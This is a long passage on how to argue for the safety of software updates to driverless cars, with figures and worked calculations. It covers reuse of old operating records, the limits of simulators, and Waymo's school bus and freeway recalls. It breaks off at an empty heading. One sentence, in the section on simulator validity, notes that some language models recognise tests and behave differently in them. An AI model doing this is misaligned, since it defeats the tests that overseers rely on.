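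Resetting the count also discards most of the evidence. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, point out that when the old version has many years of safe service, testing before the next release typically adds little by comparison.

### Keeping the whole record

The best argument for counting every mile driven by the old version is that a simple safety subsystem might catch nearly all of the driving software's dangerous errors, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The car's accident rate would then depend mostly on that subsystem, and could stay roughly constant while the learned parts changed.

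They offer this only as a first approximation, because retrained software makes different errors, and the subsystem may be worse at catching them. Suppose the old software proposes 100 dangerous manoeuvres per million miles and the subsystem blocks 99 of them. The new software proposes only 50, but they are unfamiliar and the subsystem blocks 45. Although the new software proposes half as many dangerous manoeuvres, the car carries out five per million miles instead of one.

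Zhao and colleagues show that adding the old version's miles to the new version's is also correct if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, but few updates justify that certainty.

### Giving partial credit

Small changes can make a system much less reliable, but Salako and colleagues argue that this is rare, so the old version's record is still relevant, though somewhat less so. It is hard to quantify how much less. Regulators have long accepted similar reasoning without quantifying it. A new medical device can reach the US market by a simplified route if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before.

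Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, turn such no-worse-than arguments into a calculation. Each version has an unknown chance of failing on a demand. The assessor's beliefs about the two chances form a joint distribution, which can be pictured as weight spread over a square, with the old version's chance of failure on the horizontal axis and the new version's on the vertical axis. The share of the weight on or below the diagonal is φ, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The assessor states φ and what is known about the old version, and CBI then finds the joint distribution that is worst for the new version and still fits these statements.

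In the simplest case, the assessor knows that the old version fails on a fraction p of demands. The worst-case chance that the new version fails on its next demand is then:

φ × p + (1 − φ)

With p at one in 1,000 and φ at 90%, this is about 10%. The calculation assumes that a harmful change makes the new version fail every time, because the assessor has not said how bad such a change could be.

Testing soon rules out anything that bad. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the old version fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case chance that the new version fails on a demand is 1.04 in 1,000. But even unlimited further tests can't bring it below one in 1,000, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow the old version to fail exactly that often and the new one to be exactly as good.

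An assessor who can say more about the old version can also claim more about the new one, but doubt about the change still limits that claim. In another of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old version fails about once in 1,000 demands on average, but the assessor gives it a 10% chance of failing less than once in 9,500. If φ is 90%, the 10% of doubt could fall on exactly those cases, so that the change did harm if the old version was that good. No number of tests can then show that the new version fails less than once in 9,500 demands. If φ is 99%, the limit is about one in 100,000.

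Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic to use beliefs about the old version as the starting beliefs about the new one, even when the new version is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the worst-case chance of failure after 100,000 clean tests is 2.6 in 100,000, while this shortcut gives about 0.9 in 100,000. The shortcut gives too little weight to the possibility that the old version was poor and the new one is just good enough to get through the tests.

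The limit disappears if the assessor has enough confidence that the old version contains no faults. Suppose that confidence is 50% and φ is 90%. There must then be at least a 40% chance that both versions are free of faults, and each test without a failure raises that chance. After 10,000 such tests, the worst-case chance of failure is about one in 27,000 instead of one in 1,000, and it keeps falling. Salako and Muhammad report that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini extended this work in 2024, showing how earlier operation can strengthen claims about a new version that has been used little.

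Salako and colleagues apply the idea to reactor protection software, which is simple enough that it might have no faults. A network that reads road signs is a poor candidate, because its developers can usually list scenes it gets wrong. At most, an assessor could plausibly believe that a simple safety monitor elsewhere in the car is free of faults.

### How many new miles a changed car needs

Zhao and colleagues work out what partial credit is worth to a driverless car. Let a be the old version's miles without a death and b the new version's. As before, p is the human death rate, ε is an engineering goal 100 times lower, and θ is the confidence that the old version met that goal before it was tested on the road. The lowest confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers is, very nearly:

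confidence = G ÷ [G + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(a + b) + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^b]

where G = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)^(a + b)

G stands for the case where both versions meet the goal. The term with 1 − θ covers the case where both are slightly worse than human drivers. The term with 1 − φ covers a nearly perfect old version followed by a new one slightly worse than human drivers.

The table assumes that θ is 90% and that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence in that version. The row for 95% comes from the formula, and the others come from Zhao and colleagues.

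| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 73 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One per cent of doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required, which takes more than two months at two million miles a week. At 95% confidence, the old record is no longer useful. An assessor who ignored it but was 90% confident that the new version itself met the goal would need only 69 million miles.

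More miles from the old version raise confidence in the new one only up to a point. As a grows, the term with 1 − θ shrinks towards zero, but the term with 1 − φ stays the same while G slowly falls. In an example that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues discuss, confidence in the new version peaks when the old one has handled about 500 million demands without a failure. After that, further safe operation by the old version lowers confidence in the new one. This happens because a very long record without failures suggests that the old version was nearly perfect, and the assessor's stated beliefs allow all the doubt about the change to apply to that case.

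Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues remove this effect by asking for a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must have confidence φ that the new version is no worse *whatever the old version's failure rate was*. As the old record grows without limit, the lowest confidence in the new version then approaches:

φ(1 − ε)^b ÷ [φ(1 − ε)^b + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^b]

This is the previous section's formula for a single version, with φ in place of θ. Before the new version has driven, the result is φ, so even an endless safe record from the old version cannot make the assessor more confident in the new version than in the change. The previous section's mileages also apply, so an assessor who is 90% sure that the change did no harm needs 69 million miles driven by the new version to reach 95% confidence.

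### The same car in a different season

The same mathematics applies when the system stays fixed and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven in a city during autumn and winter, and an assessor who wants to make a claim about spring and summer. Adverse scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of the colder season's driving and 9% of the warmer season's. On this basis, the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in the warmer season. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The claim to be supported for spring and summer is weaker, at no more than one failure in 1,000 scenarios.

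With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, where it levels off, so more winter driving would add almost nothing. The assessor's beliefs determine this limit.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues equate 1,000 winter scenarios with about 120 summer ones, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. By the single-version formula, going from 84.4% to 89.9% on summer evidence alone would take about 550 more scenarios. The ratio is therefore best read as an illustration that old evidence counts for much less than new evidence.

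The 90% is also a judgement. The drop from 14% to 9% shows which way the risk probably moved, but summer may bring more cyclists and more children near the road. Littlewood and colleagues describe a notorious error of this kind, in which the designers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused the inertial platform from Ariane 4 because they mistakenly believed the new rocket would be no more demanding.

The example does not directly apply to the retrained sign reader, because the car's software is the same in both seasons. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

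### Whether a retrained network is likely to be no worse

For an update, the value of the old record depends mainly on φ, so the company has to justify the number it uses. The justification is strongest when the effects of the change can't spread. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent monitor that can trigger a safety action. If the design is sound, the new system can fail dangerously only where the old one would have failed too, so it is no worse, whatever the old failure rate was. This suits a reactor better than a car, because a needless shutdown is safe but needless braking may not be. The effects of retraining can spread because the network's tasks share weights.

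A company could also base φ on how past updates turned out. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 50% is a cautious value after a bug fix, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. But a φ of 50% lets the new version take almost no credit for the old version's record. Under the rule that gives a 6/7 chance of another success after five out of five, a company would need 18 harmless updates in a row to justify 95%, and 98 to justify 99%. With monthly releases, the first would take a year and a half and the second about eight years. The company would also have to know that each update was harmless. It could not learn this from driving data where deaths are concerned, because no version would have driven far enough. A record of past updates is therefore much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones.

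Paired tests can justify a high φ much sooner. In the earlier example of 10,000 paired scenarios, the new version fixed 38 failures and introduced 22. An assessor with no prior opinion could be about 98% confident that the new version fails less often in scenarios like these. But this confidence applies only to failures that the simulator can reproduce, and a missed pedestrian and a clumsy stop each count as one failure.

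If more testing gives the old version a very long safe record, it also becomes less likely that a retrained version will match it. Such a record makes it more likely that the old system was an unusually good product of its development process, a possibility that Salako and colleagues note. Retraining with similar data and methods repeats much the same process, but the result can be quite different, as the two equally accurate classifiers that Yan and colleagues compared show. If the old network was unusually good, the new one will probably be closer to average.

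Unconditional improvement is therefore hard to defend for a retrained network. In the worst case in Salako and colleagues' calculations, an inadequate new version follows an excellent old one. They expect readers to object that experience would not typically support this case, but it is not so far-fetched for retraining.

Salako and colleagues also assume in their calculations that the old version never failed, and they leave the case of failures to later work. The taxi's old version had killed nobody, but the engineers changed it because it had misread a temporary sign. Its miles might count as evidence about deaths, but not about sign reading. The company should give the old record no credit for sign reading or for anything else that happens often enough to test again. Deaths are too rare to retest, so some credit is reasonable there, provided that the company publishes its value for φ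 and the evidence behind it.

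## What simulation can miss

Simulated tests can justify confidence in an update only if the simulator reproduces the failures that matter. Simulator validity is how well results in a simulator predict results in the real world. A simulator can misrepresent sensor data, physics or other people's behaviour, and it can omit some situations.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose the temporary sign stands in low sun after rain, and glare hides half of it from the taxi's camera. If the simulator draws the whole sign, the sign reader will pass a test that it would fail at the site. Many simulators avoid this problem by giving the driving software every object's position. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, lets carmakers assume perfect perception in its virtual crash-avoidance tests, although the virtual sensors must have the same position, field of view and range as the real ones.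 This assumption is reasonable for testing how a car reacts to something it has already detected.

Euro NCAP also accepts simplified vehicle dynamics, provided the model includes the characteristics that matter in the test. Getting one of those wrong can reverse the result. A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. In simulation, a taxi travelling at 40 mph that slows by 8 metres per second every second stops in 20 metres, 5 metres short of a worker standing 25 metres ahead. If the real road is wet and the taxi can slow by only 5 metres per second every second, the same decision by the software leaves it needing 32 metres, and it hits the worker at about 19 mph.

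Errors in how a simulator models other people's behaviour are harder to find, because people may change what they do once the system is in use. Drivers who learn that driverless taxis always give way might start to cut in front of them more often. A simulator built from recordings of ordinary traffic would not contain that habit. Simulators of the human body can have a similar weakness. Villa-Tamayo, Colmegna and Breton note in *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* that those used to design diabetes treatments often include too little of the variation in patients' behaviour.

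A situation is missing if the simulator cannot produce it, such as a worker holding up a sign by hand when nobody has modelled one. Engineers could check the misleading results of the other three errors against the road, but a missing situation produces no result to prompt a check. Such gaps can be large even in a well-funded programme, as the collisions missing from Waymo's scenario library showed.

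### Faults outside the simulated boundary

Engineers also have to decide which parts of the service to simulate and which to assume are working. For example, Waymo's collision avoidance tests leave out sensor failures. According to Kusano and colleagues, the company examines those failures through hazard analysis, checks of the vehicle platform and simulated deployments.

Simulations often leave out human assistance. A simulation might assume that a remote assistant always answers a driverless taxi's question correctly and immediately. Real assistants make mistakes, and a mistake by one contributed to Waymo's problems with school buses. Even a correct answer can come too late, since a taxi moving at 25 mph covers about 33 metres during a three-second connection delay.

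Simulation can also hide map errors. If engineers build the simulated road from the same map that the taxi uses, the two always agree, so a lane that closed last week is open in both. To find such faults, the engineers have to introduce them on purpose, by giving the taxi an outdated map, cutting its connection or making the simulated assistant give a wrong answer.

According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the original international rules for automated driving do not address remote assistance or connectivity either. The UN group that drafted the rules has listed both topics as future work.

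### Why more simulated miles cannot fill the gap

Engineers can split a system's failure rate into a part from situations that the simulator contains and a part from those that it lacks. Let u be the share of real demands that the simulator lacks, p the chance of failure on the demands it contains, and q the chance of failure on the missing ones:

failure rate = (1 − u) × p + u × q

Simulation provides evidence about p but none about q. Without other evidence, the assessor has to allow for a system that fails on every missing demand, which makes q equal to 1:

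worst-case failure rate = (1 − u) × p + u

Suppose one real demand in 10,000 is missing from the simulator, and testing supports a limit of one failure in 1,000,000 on the rest. The worst-case rate is 0.9999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001, or about 101 failures per million demands. That is roughly 100 times the limit from simulation, and more testing barely reduces it:

| Failure-free simulated demands | Limit from simulation, at 95% confidence | Worst-case failures per million real demands |
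|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 101 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 100 |

The worst case is pessimistic, because a car that meets something unfamiliar will often slow down and handle it safely. But even if the car fails on only half of the demands missing from the simulation, its failure rate is still about 51 per million, and nearly all of those failures come from the missing demands.

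Physical tests can help much more. If engineers know which situations the simulation misses, they can stage them on a closed track. About 300 such tests without a failure would support a limit of one failure in 100 on the missing demands, and the overall limit would fall from 101 to about 2 per million. Each of the two limits has 95% confidence, so the engineers can be at least 90% confident that both hold. The staged tests would have to reflect how often each missing situation occurs, and engineers cannot stage situations that nobody has thought of.

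The engineers also need evidence for u, which they can get from ordinary driving by checking whether the simulator could have produced each real demand. If it could have produced 30,000 in a row, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than one in 10,000. A fleet driving two million miles a week would take about a year and a half to meet 30,000 temporary signs, at one every 5,000 miles. It would take a week and a half to meet 30,000 cars cutting in, which happen every 100 miles in the earlier example. This check is far quicker than waiting for accidents because it doesn't require the car to fail.

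### Testing a simulator against the world

The formula also depends on the simulator being right about the situations it does contain. Engineers can test this with matched runs, in which they stage a scene on a track and simulate the same scene. Waymo uses track tests this way to validate its performance estimates from simulation. Comparing intermediate steps as well as outcomes helps locate errors. If the real taxi detects the sign later than the simulated taxi does, the camera model is probably wrong. If both brake at the same moment but the real taxi takes longer to stop, the error is more likely in the simulated physics. Matched runs can show little about other people's behaviour, because the people on a track follow a script.

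In a sensitivity test, engineers change an uncertain assumption to see whether the result changes. The taxi in the braking example stops in time if it can slow by more than about 6.4 metres per second every second. If the engineers are unsure whether it can do that on a wet road, they know to measure its wet braking on the track.

Engineers can also predict what will happen after a release and compare the prediction with the results. Suppose they expect the cars to brake hard 40 times in the first 100,000 miles, but the cars do so 90 times. Chance would almost never produce so large a difference, so either the simulator is wrong or the cars are meeting a different mix of situations than the engineers simulated. This comparison works for common events, but a small release will not include enough serious crashes to test a prediction about them.

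In their paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues show how to judge whether a simulated failure rate is close enough to the real one. The difference between the two measured rates comes partly from chance in each sample and partly from the simulator's bias. More runs reduce the effect of chance but not the bias, which can only be reduced by improving the simulator.

In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the rates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. If the simulated rate stayed the same, even unlimited simulation would raise confidence to only about 85%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. The engineers then improve the simulator, get 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and narrowly reach 95% confidence.

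That pass is weak evidence. With a road rate of 3.4%, a tolerance of two points would accept a simulator that reproduced fewer than half of the near misses. The check is even weaker when failures are rare, because five hundred road scenarios will almost certainly include no deaths, and a simulator that never produces one will appear to match. Zhao and colleagues also warn that two similar rates can come from very different failures. They suggest combining the comparison with evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its developers built it. A later method might give a level of confidence that the car is no worse on the road than in simulation. Assessors could then apply the no-worse-than calculations used for software updates, with the simulated car in place of the old version.

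In the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, the crash rates of simulated and real human drivers differed by only about 2%, partly because the researchers had tuned the simulated drivers to crash like real ones. The figures are also for human drivers, so they show little about how well the simulator predicts an automated car's crashes, especially those caused by perception errors. Language models add a further difficulty because some can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

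### Credibility assessment

No single comparison can establish whether a simulator is valid, so regulators have turned to credibility assessment, which judges whether a simulation tool is trustworthy enough for a particular use. Assessors compare the tool's results with reality and also examine how its developers built it, how skilled its users are, and whether a result can be traced to the models and settings that produced it.

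The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their virtual testing tools meet "strict credibility criteria". A proposed amendment from two weeks before the vote, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolset and identify its limitations. Under the accompanying draft guidance, assessors may run some of their confirmatory tests virtually but should stay within what the tools can do.

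A simulator can be credible for one purpose and useless for another. The tools that predict the taxi's stopping distance to within half a metre may still draw temporary signs badly. A written list of limitations would help an assessor notice this, but it would help less with missing situations, because manufacturers can list only the gaps they know about. A footnote in a proposed addition to the guidance acknowledges part of the problem, stating that no single measure can robustly document how much of the operating conditions the tests cover.

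### A simulator in place of animal trials

The UVA/Padova simulator, developed at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova in Italy, shows how such judgements have worked out over many years. Engineers use it to test artificial pancreas software, which reads a glucose sensor under the skin and controls an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia).

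*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the first version of the simulator. It has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each patient has a different set of values for the model's 26 adjustable parameters, such as how strongly the body responds to insulin. The simulator also reproduces the errors of three commercial glucose sensors and the delays of two insulin pumps.

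The developers had less data on real patients than a reader might assume from these numbers. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) explains that reliable data on how the parameters vary together existed only for adults without diabetes. The developers assumed that the parameters vary together in the same way in people with diabetes, and shifted some of the averages. They then adjusted the averages again to create the simulated adolescents and children.

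The developers checked the virtual patients by reproducing three sets of results from real patients: how much a dose of insulin lowers glucose in different people, the glucose curves of children in a clinical trial, and the curves of adults in whom doctors had deliberately caused moderate hypoglycaemia. They also compared the simulated sensor errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients and found no significant difference.

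In January 2008 the US FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of these control programs. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that a large simulation represents the differences between people better than a small animal trial. It can also include faults too dangerous to try on anyone. In one test, a pump emptied its 300-unit reservoir at full speed. A virtual patient very sensitive to insulin reached the threshold for low blood sugar in 37.5 minutes, while an insensitive one took more than two hours.

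Three months later, the FDA allowed a trial in people solely on the basis of simulated tests. Simulation had helped the developers get from design to regulatory approval in under six months, compared with years for animal trials, but Kovatchev and colleagues stress that it was "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (Cobelli, Maran and colleagues, 2010) describes the human trial, which was small and closely supervised. Twenty adults stayed in a clinic for 22 hours on two occasions. On one, they chose their own insulin doses under a doctor's supervision. On the other, the software controlled the doses for 14.5 hours. With the software in control, episodes of hypoglycaemia at night fell from 23 to 5, and the share of the night spent in the target range rose from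 64% to 78%. No children took part, although children and adolescents made up two thirds of the virtual patients.

*The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that, in further trials, hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in real patients than in virtual ones. The simulator had reproduced the glucose curves of people with low blood sugar without correctly predicting how often low blood sugar would occur. This error was dangerous because it made control software look safer than it was.

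The cause was that the original model left out a biological effect: insulin removes glucose from the blood more strongly when glucose falls below a certain level. Dalla Man and colleagues added this effect in a 2013 version, along with a model of glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. They also lowered the virtual patients' average resting glucose from 140 to 120 milligrams per decilitre, to match what they had seen in trials. They compared the new version with 96 glucose curves from 24 patients after dinner and breakfast, and this time the frequency of hypoglycaemia matched well.

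The FDA had accepted both versions of the simulator for a single meal only. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that in both, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at any time of day. A real person's response to insulin varies over the day, so Dalla Man and colleagues warn that simulations of several meals would be unrealistic. But such simulations were easy to run, and Kovatchev and colleagues had themselves simulated three days with three meals each to compare control programs. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal*, extended the simulator's valid range from one meal to one day by adding this daily variation and the rise in glucose that many patients have before dawn.

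*A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* reports that physical activity was missing too. Exercise can lower blood sugar sharply. If a patient exercises after one meal in ten, u is 10%, and no number of simulated meals at rest can bring the worst-case failure rate below 10%. To test insulin doses around exercise, the researchers used another simulator, whose developers had built its virtual patients from the data of 20 people who ate and exercised under observation.

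## Waymo's school bus and closed freeway fixes

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses and driving into closed freeway lanes. The cars continued to do both after the updates. Official filings give dates for most of the events, which can help assess how much the updates achieved.

### A regression at school buses

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers generally have to wait until the arm goes back in. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

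Waymo explains the school bus fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to stop its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the road. Because the fault appeared only when the new predictions fed into the older features, engineers who tested the predictions alone could easily have missed it.

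Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September its monitoring detected the first event that Waymo traces to this fault, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. In October engineers investigated a rise in such events, found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send the fix out ahead of the next regular release, and Waymo installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December the company filed a recall of 3,067 cars, all of which already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

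This fault can't explain every report. Atlanta's schools had recorded six cases since May, the first about three months before the August release, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). In Austin, Texas, the school district wrote to Waymo on 20 November about 19 illegal passes that school year, as The Washington Times reported. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. It also told NHTSA that five incidents in November happened after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Those five are weaker evidence against the remedy than they seem, because some of the cars may not yet have received the update.

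Violations in the new year are much stronger evidence. Austin had documented 23 incidents by 23 January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation. A district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the incidents had continued after the recall.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes one of these incidents in detail. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car met an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, and there were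 no crashes.

The November fix was for a car that wrongly moves out of a school bus's way on its own. This car stopped and requested help, so the fix may have worked as intended and still left children exposed to a passing car. But the car also needed help to tell whether the bus's signals were active, in daylight and clear weather, which suggests that its software had trouble interpreting them.

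On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked. The query covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. The agency wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

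### What a majority of later incidents proves

The later incidents show that the remedy did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, but it may have made this less frequent. The rollout ended 89 days after the August release, and the recall query came 354 days after that, so the period after the remedy was about four times as long as the period before it. If the rate of incidents had stayed the same, about 80% of them would have come after the remedy. NHTSA says only that a majority did. The table shows what different majorities would mean.

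| Share of incidents after 17 November 2025 | Change in incidents per week |
|---:|---|
| 51% | down 74% |
| 60% | down 62% |
| 70% | down 41% |
| 80% | no change |
| 90% | more than doubled |

The share that would indicate no change also depends on the starting date. If NHTSA's total includes Atlanta's cases from May onwards, the earlier period lasts about 200 days, and that share falls from 80% to 64%.

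Incidents per week are also a poor measure, because a car can pass a stopped school bus only if it encounters one. Summer holidays removed about ten weeks of these encounters from the later period, while fleet growth added more. The December 2025 recall covered 3,067 cars, and a November 2026 recall that seems to cover Waymo's whole driverless fleet lists 4,488. The useful measure is violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) tells Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but no such count appears to be public.

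The number of reports also depends on how violations are detected. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relies on people who happen to see a violation. Publicity probably made such witnesses more likely to report what they saw, which would raise the later count even if the cars drove no worse.

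Austin's cameras make the district's figures easier to compare over time. The district counted 19 incidents in roughly 13 weeks of school up to 20 November, and four more in roughly six weeks of school up to 23 January. The rate fell from about 1.5 a week to about 0.7. If the true rate had stayed the same, a drop at least this large would happen by chance about one time in ten. The remedy may well have helped, but the numbers are small and don't account for any change in how many Waymo cars were driving in Austin.

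In December 2025, Waymo said that the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, and it refused to suspend service at school times, Axios reported. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also said that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure covers all of Waymo's driving and is weak evidence of how its cars handle school buses, because crash statistics don't count a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone.

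Koopman took the opposite view, based on a rough calculation that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Both claims could be right, since Koopman's covers the record up to the NTSB investigation and Waymo's covers only the updated software. Settling the matter would require the number of violations per stopped bus for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. Before it decided on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, but the filing does not give the rates. The five human drivers on 12 January can't be used to estimate the human rate, because the NTSB chose that bus stop for study after a Waymo car had passed the bus.

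Even a car that beats human drivers can have a defect worth repairing. Waymo accepted as much by filing the recall.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway service around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the problems with closed lanes began in Phoenix. One car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve how it learned of closures and responded to them.

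Even after those changes, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into active roadworks on 18 May. Waymo said the software may have prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the roadworks, or may have failed to recognise the roadworks at all. Better information about planned closures would help with the Phoenix fault, but a car with that information may still enter a closure if its software ranks another hazard as more urgent.

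Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. It decided on a recall on 8 June. Its first filing, sent to NHTSA on 17 June, covered 3,871 cars. Waymo promised details once a remedy was in place and gave them in an amended filing on 2 July. New software recognised freeway roadworks better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside them. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one. It began updating cars on 16 June, began to return to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

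*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November, citing the second recall filing. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing, which Wilkins quotes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes an update completed that day as the fix for a different fault, in how cars respond to officers directing traffic at junctions. One release may have contained both changes. On 9 November, three more cars drove into freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones.

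Two days later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permits in the state, barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering places where people were working, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other cities, but kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

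On 19 November Waymo filed the second freeway recall, for 4,488 cars, while it was still working on a remedy. It is keeping the cars off freeways until it has one, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). While the cars are off freeways they pose no risk to road workers there, but no driverless trips are testing a repair.

### Counting closures instead of cars

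The freeway record contains 13 named entries before the June remedy and 11 after it. These totals are even weaker evidence about the rate than the school bus figures, because public accounts do not give the number of freeway miles or of closures that the cars handled correctly. The accounts also do not establish whether any car entered a closed lane between late June and the end of September.

The entries also came in groups, with five cars on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on each of two days in November. Because the cars run the same software, seven entries on one day may be one failure repeated seven times. If Waymo sends more cars along a route, the number of entries can rise even if the software misjudges closures no more often.

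The update of 6 November clearly did not end the problem, since three more entries followed on 9 November. Whether those entries suggest that it made the cars worse depends on how they are grouped. There were eight entries in the 37 days to 6 November, or about one every four or five days. If every entry were independent, there would be only about a 3% chance of three or more in the next three days, which would suggest that the update had made the cars worse. But if the three cars on 5 November shared a single mistake, and so did the three on 9 November, each group counts as one failure. The earlier period then contains six failures, and the chance of at least one more in three days is almost 40%. In that case, the update may have helped, harmed or had no effect.

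Waymo could have learned more by watching for longer. About two and a half weeks without a failure would have shown, with 95% confidence under the rule for failure-free testing, that the rate had fallen below six failures per 37 days. Showing a 90% drop would take about six months without a failure. Both figures assume that the cars drive as many freeway miles past as many closures as before. A fleet that avoids the closures will pass the test even if it reads cones no better than before.

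It is also unclear whether the autumn entries had the same cause as those in May. The June remedy may have been incomplete, or a later release may have undone part of it. Some of the cars may have used Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, which the November recall covers along with the fifth generation, while the June recall covered only the fifth. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and an incident count is not enough to determine which one is correct.

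Potter reports that Waymo replied that the entries had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo also cites 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over all its driverless miles. The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety, because eleven entries without one are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision chance of up to about 24% per entry, or higher if the entries were not independent. As with the school buses, a good overall crash rate can hide a rare behaviour that endangers a particular group of people.

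### What is public about the simulations

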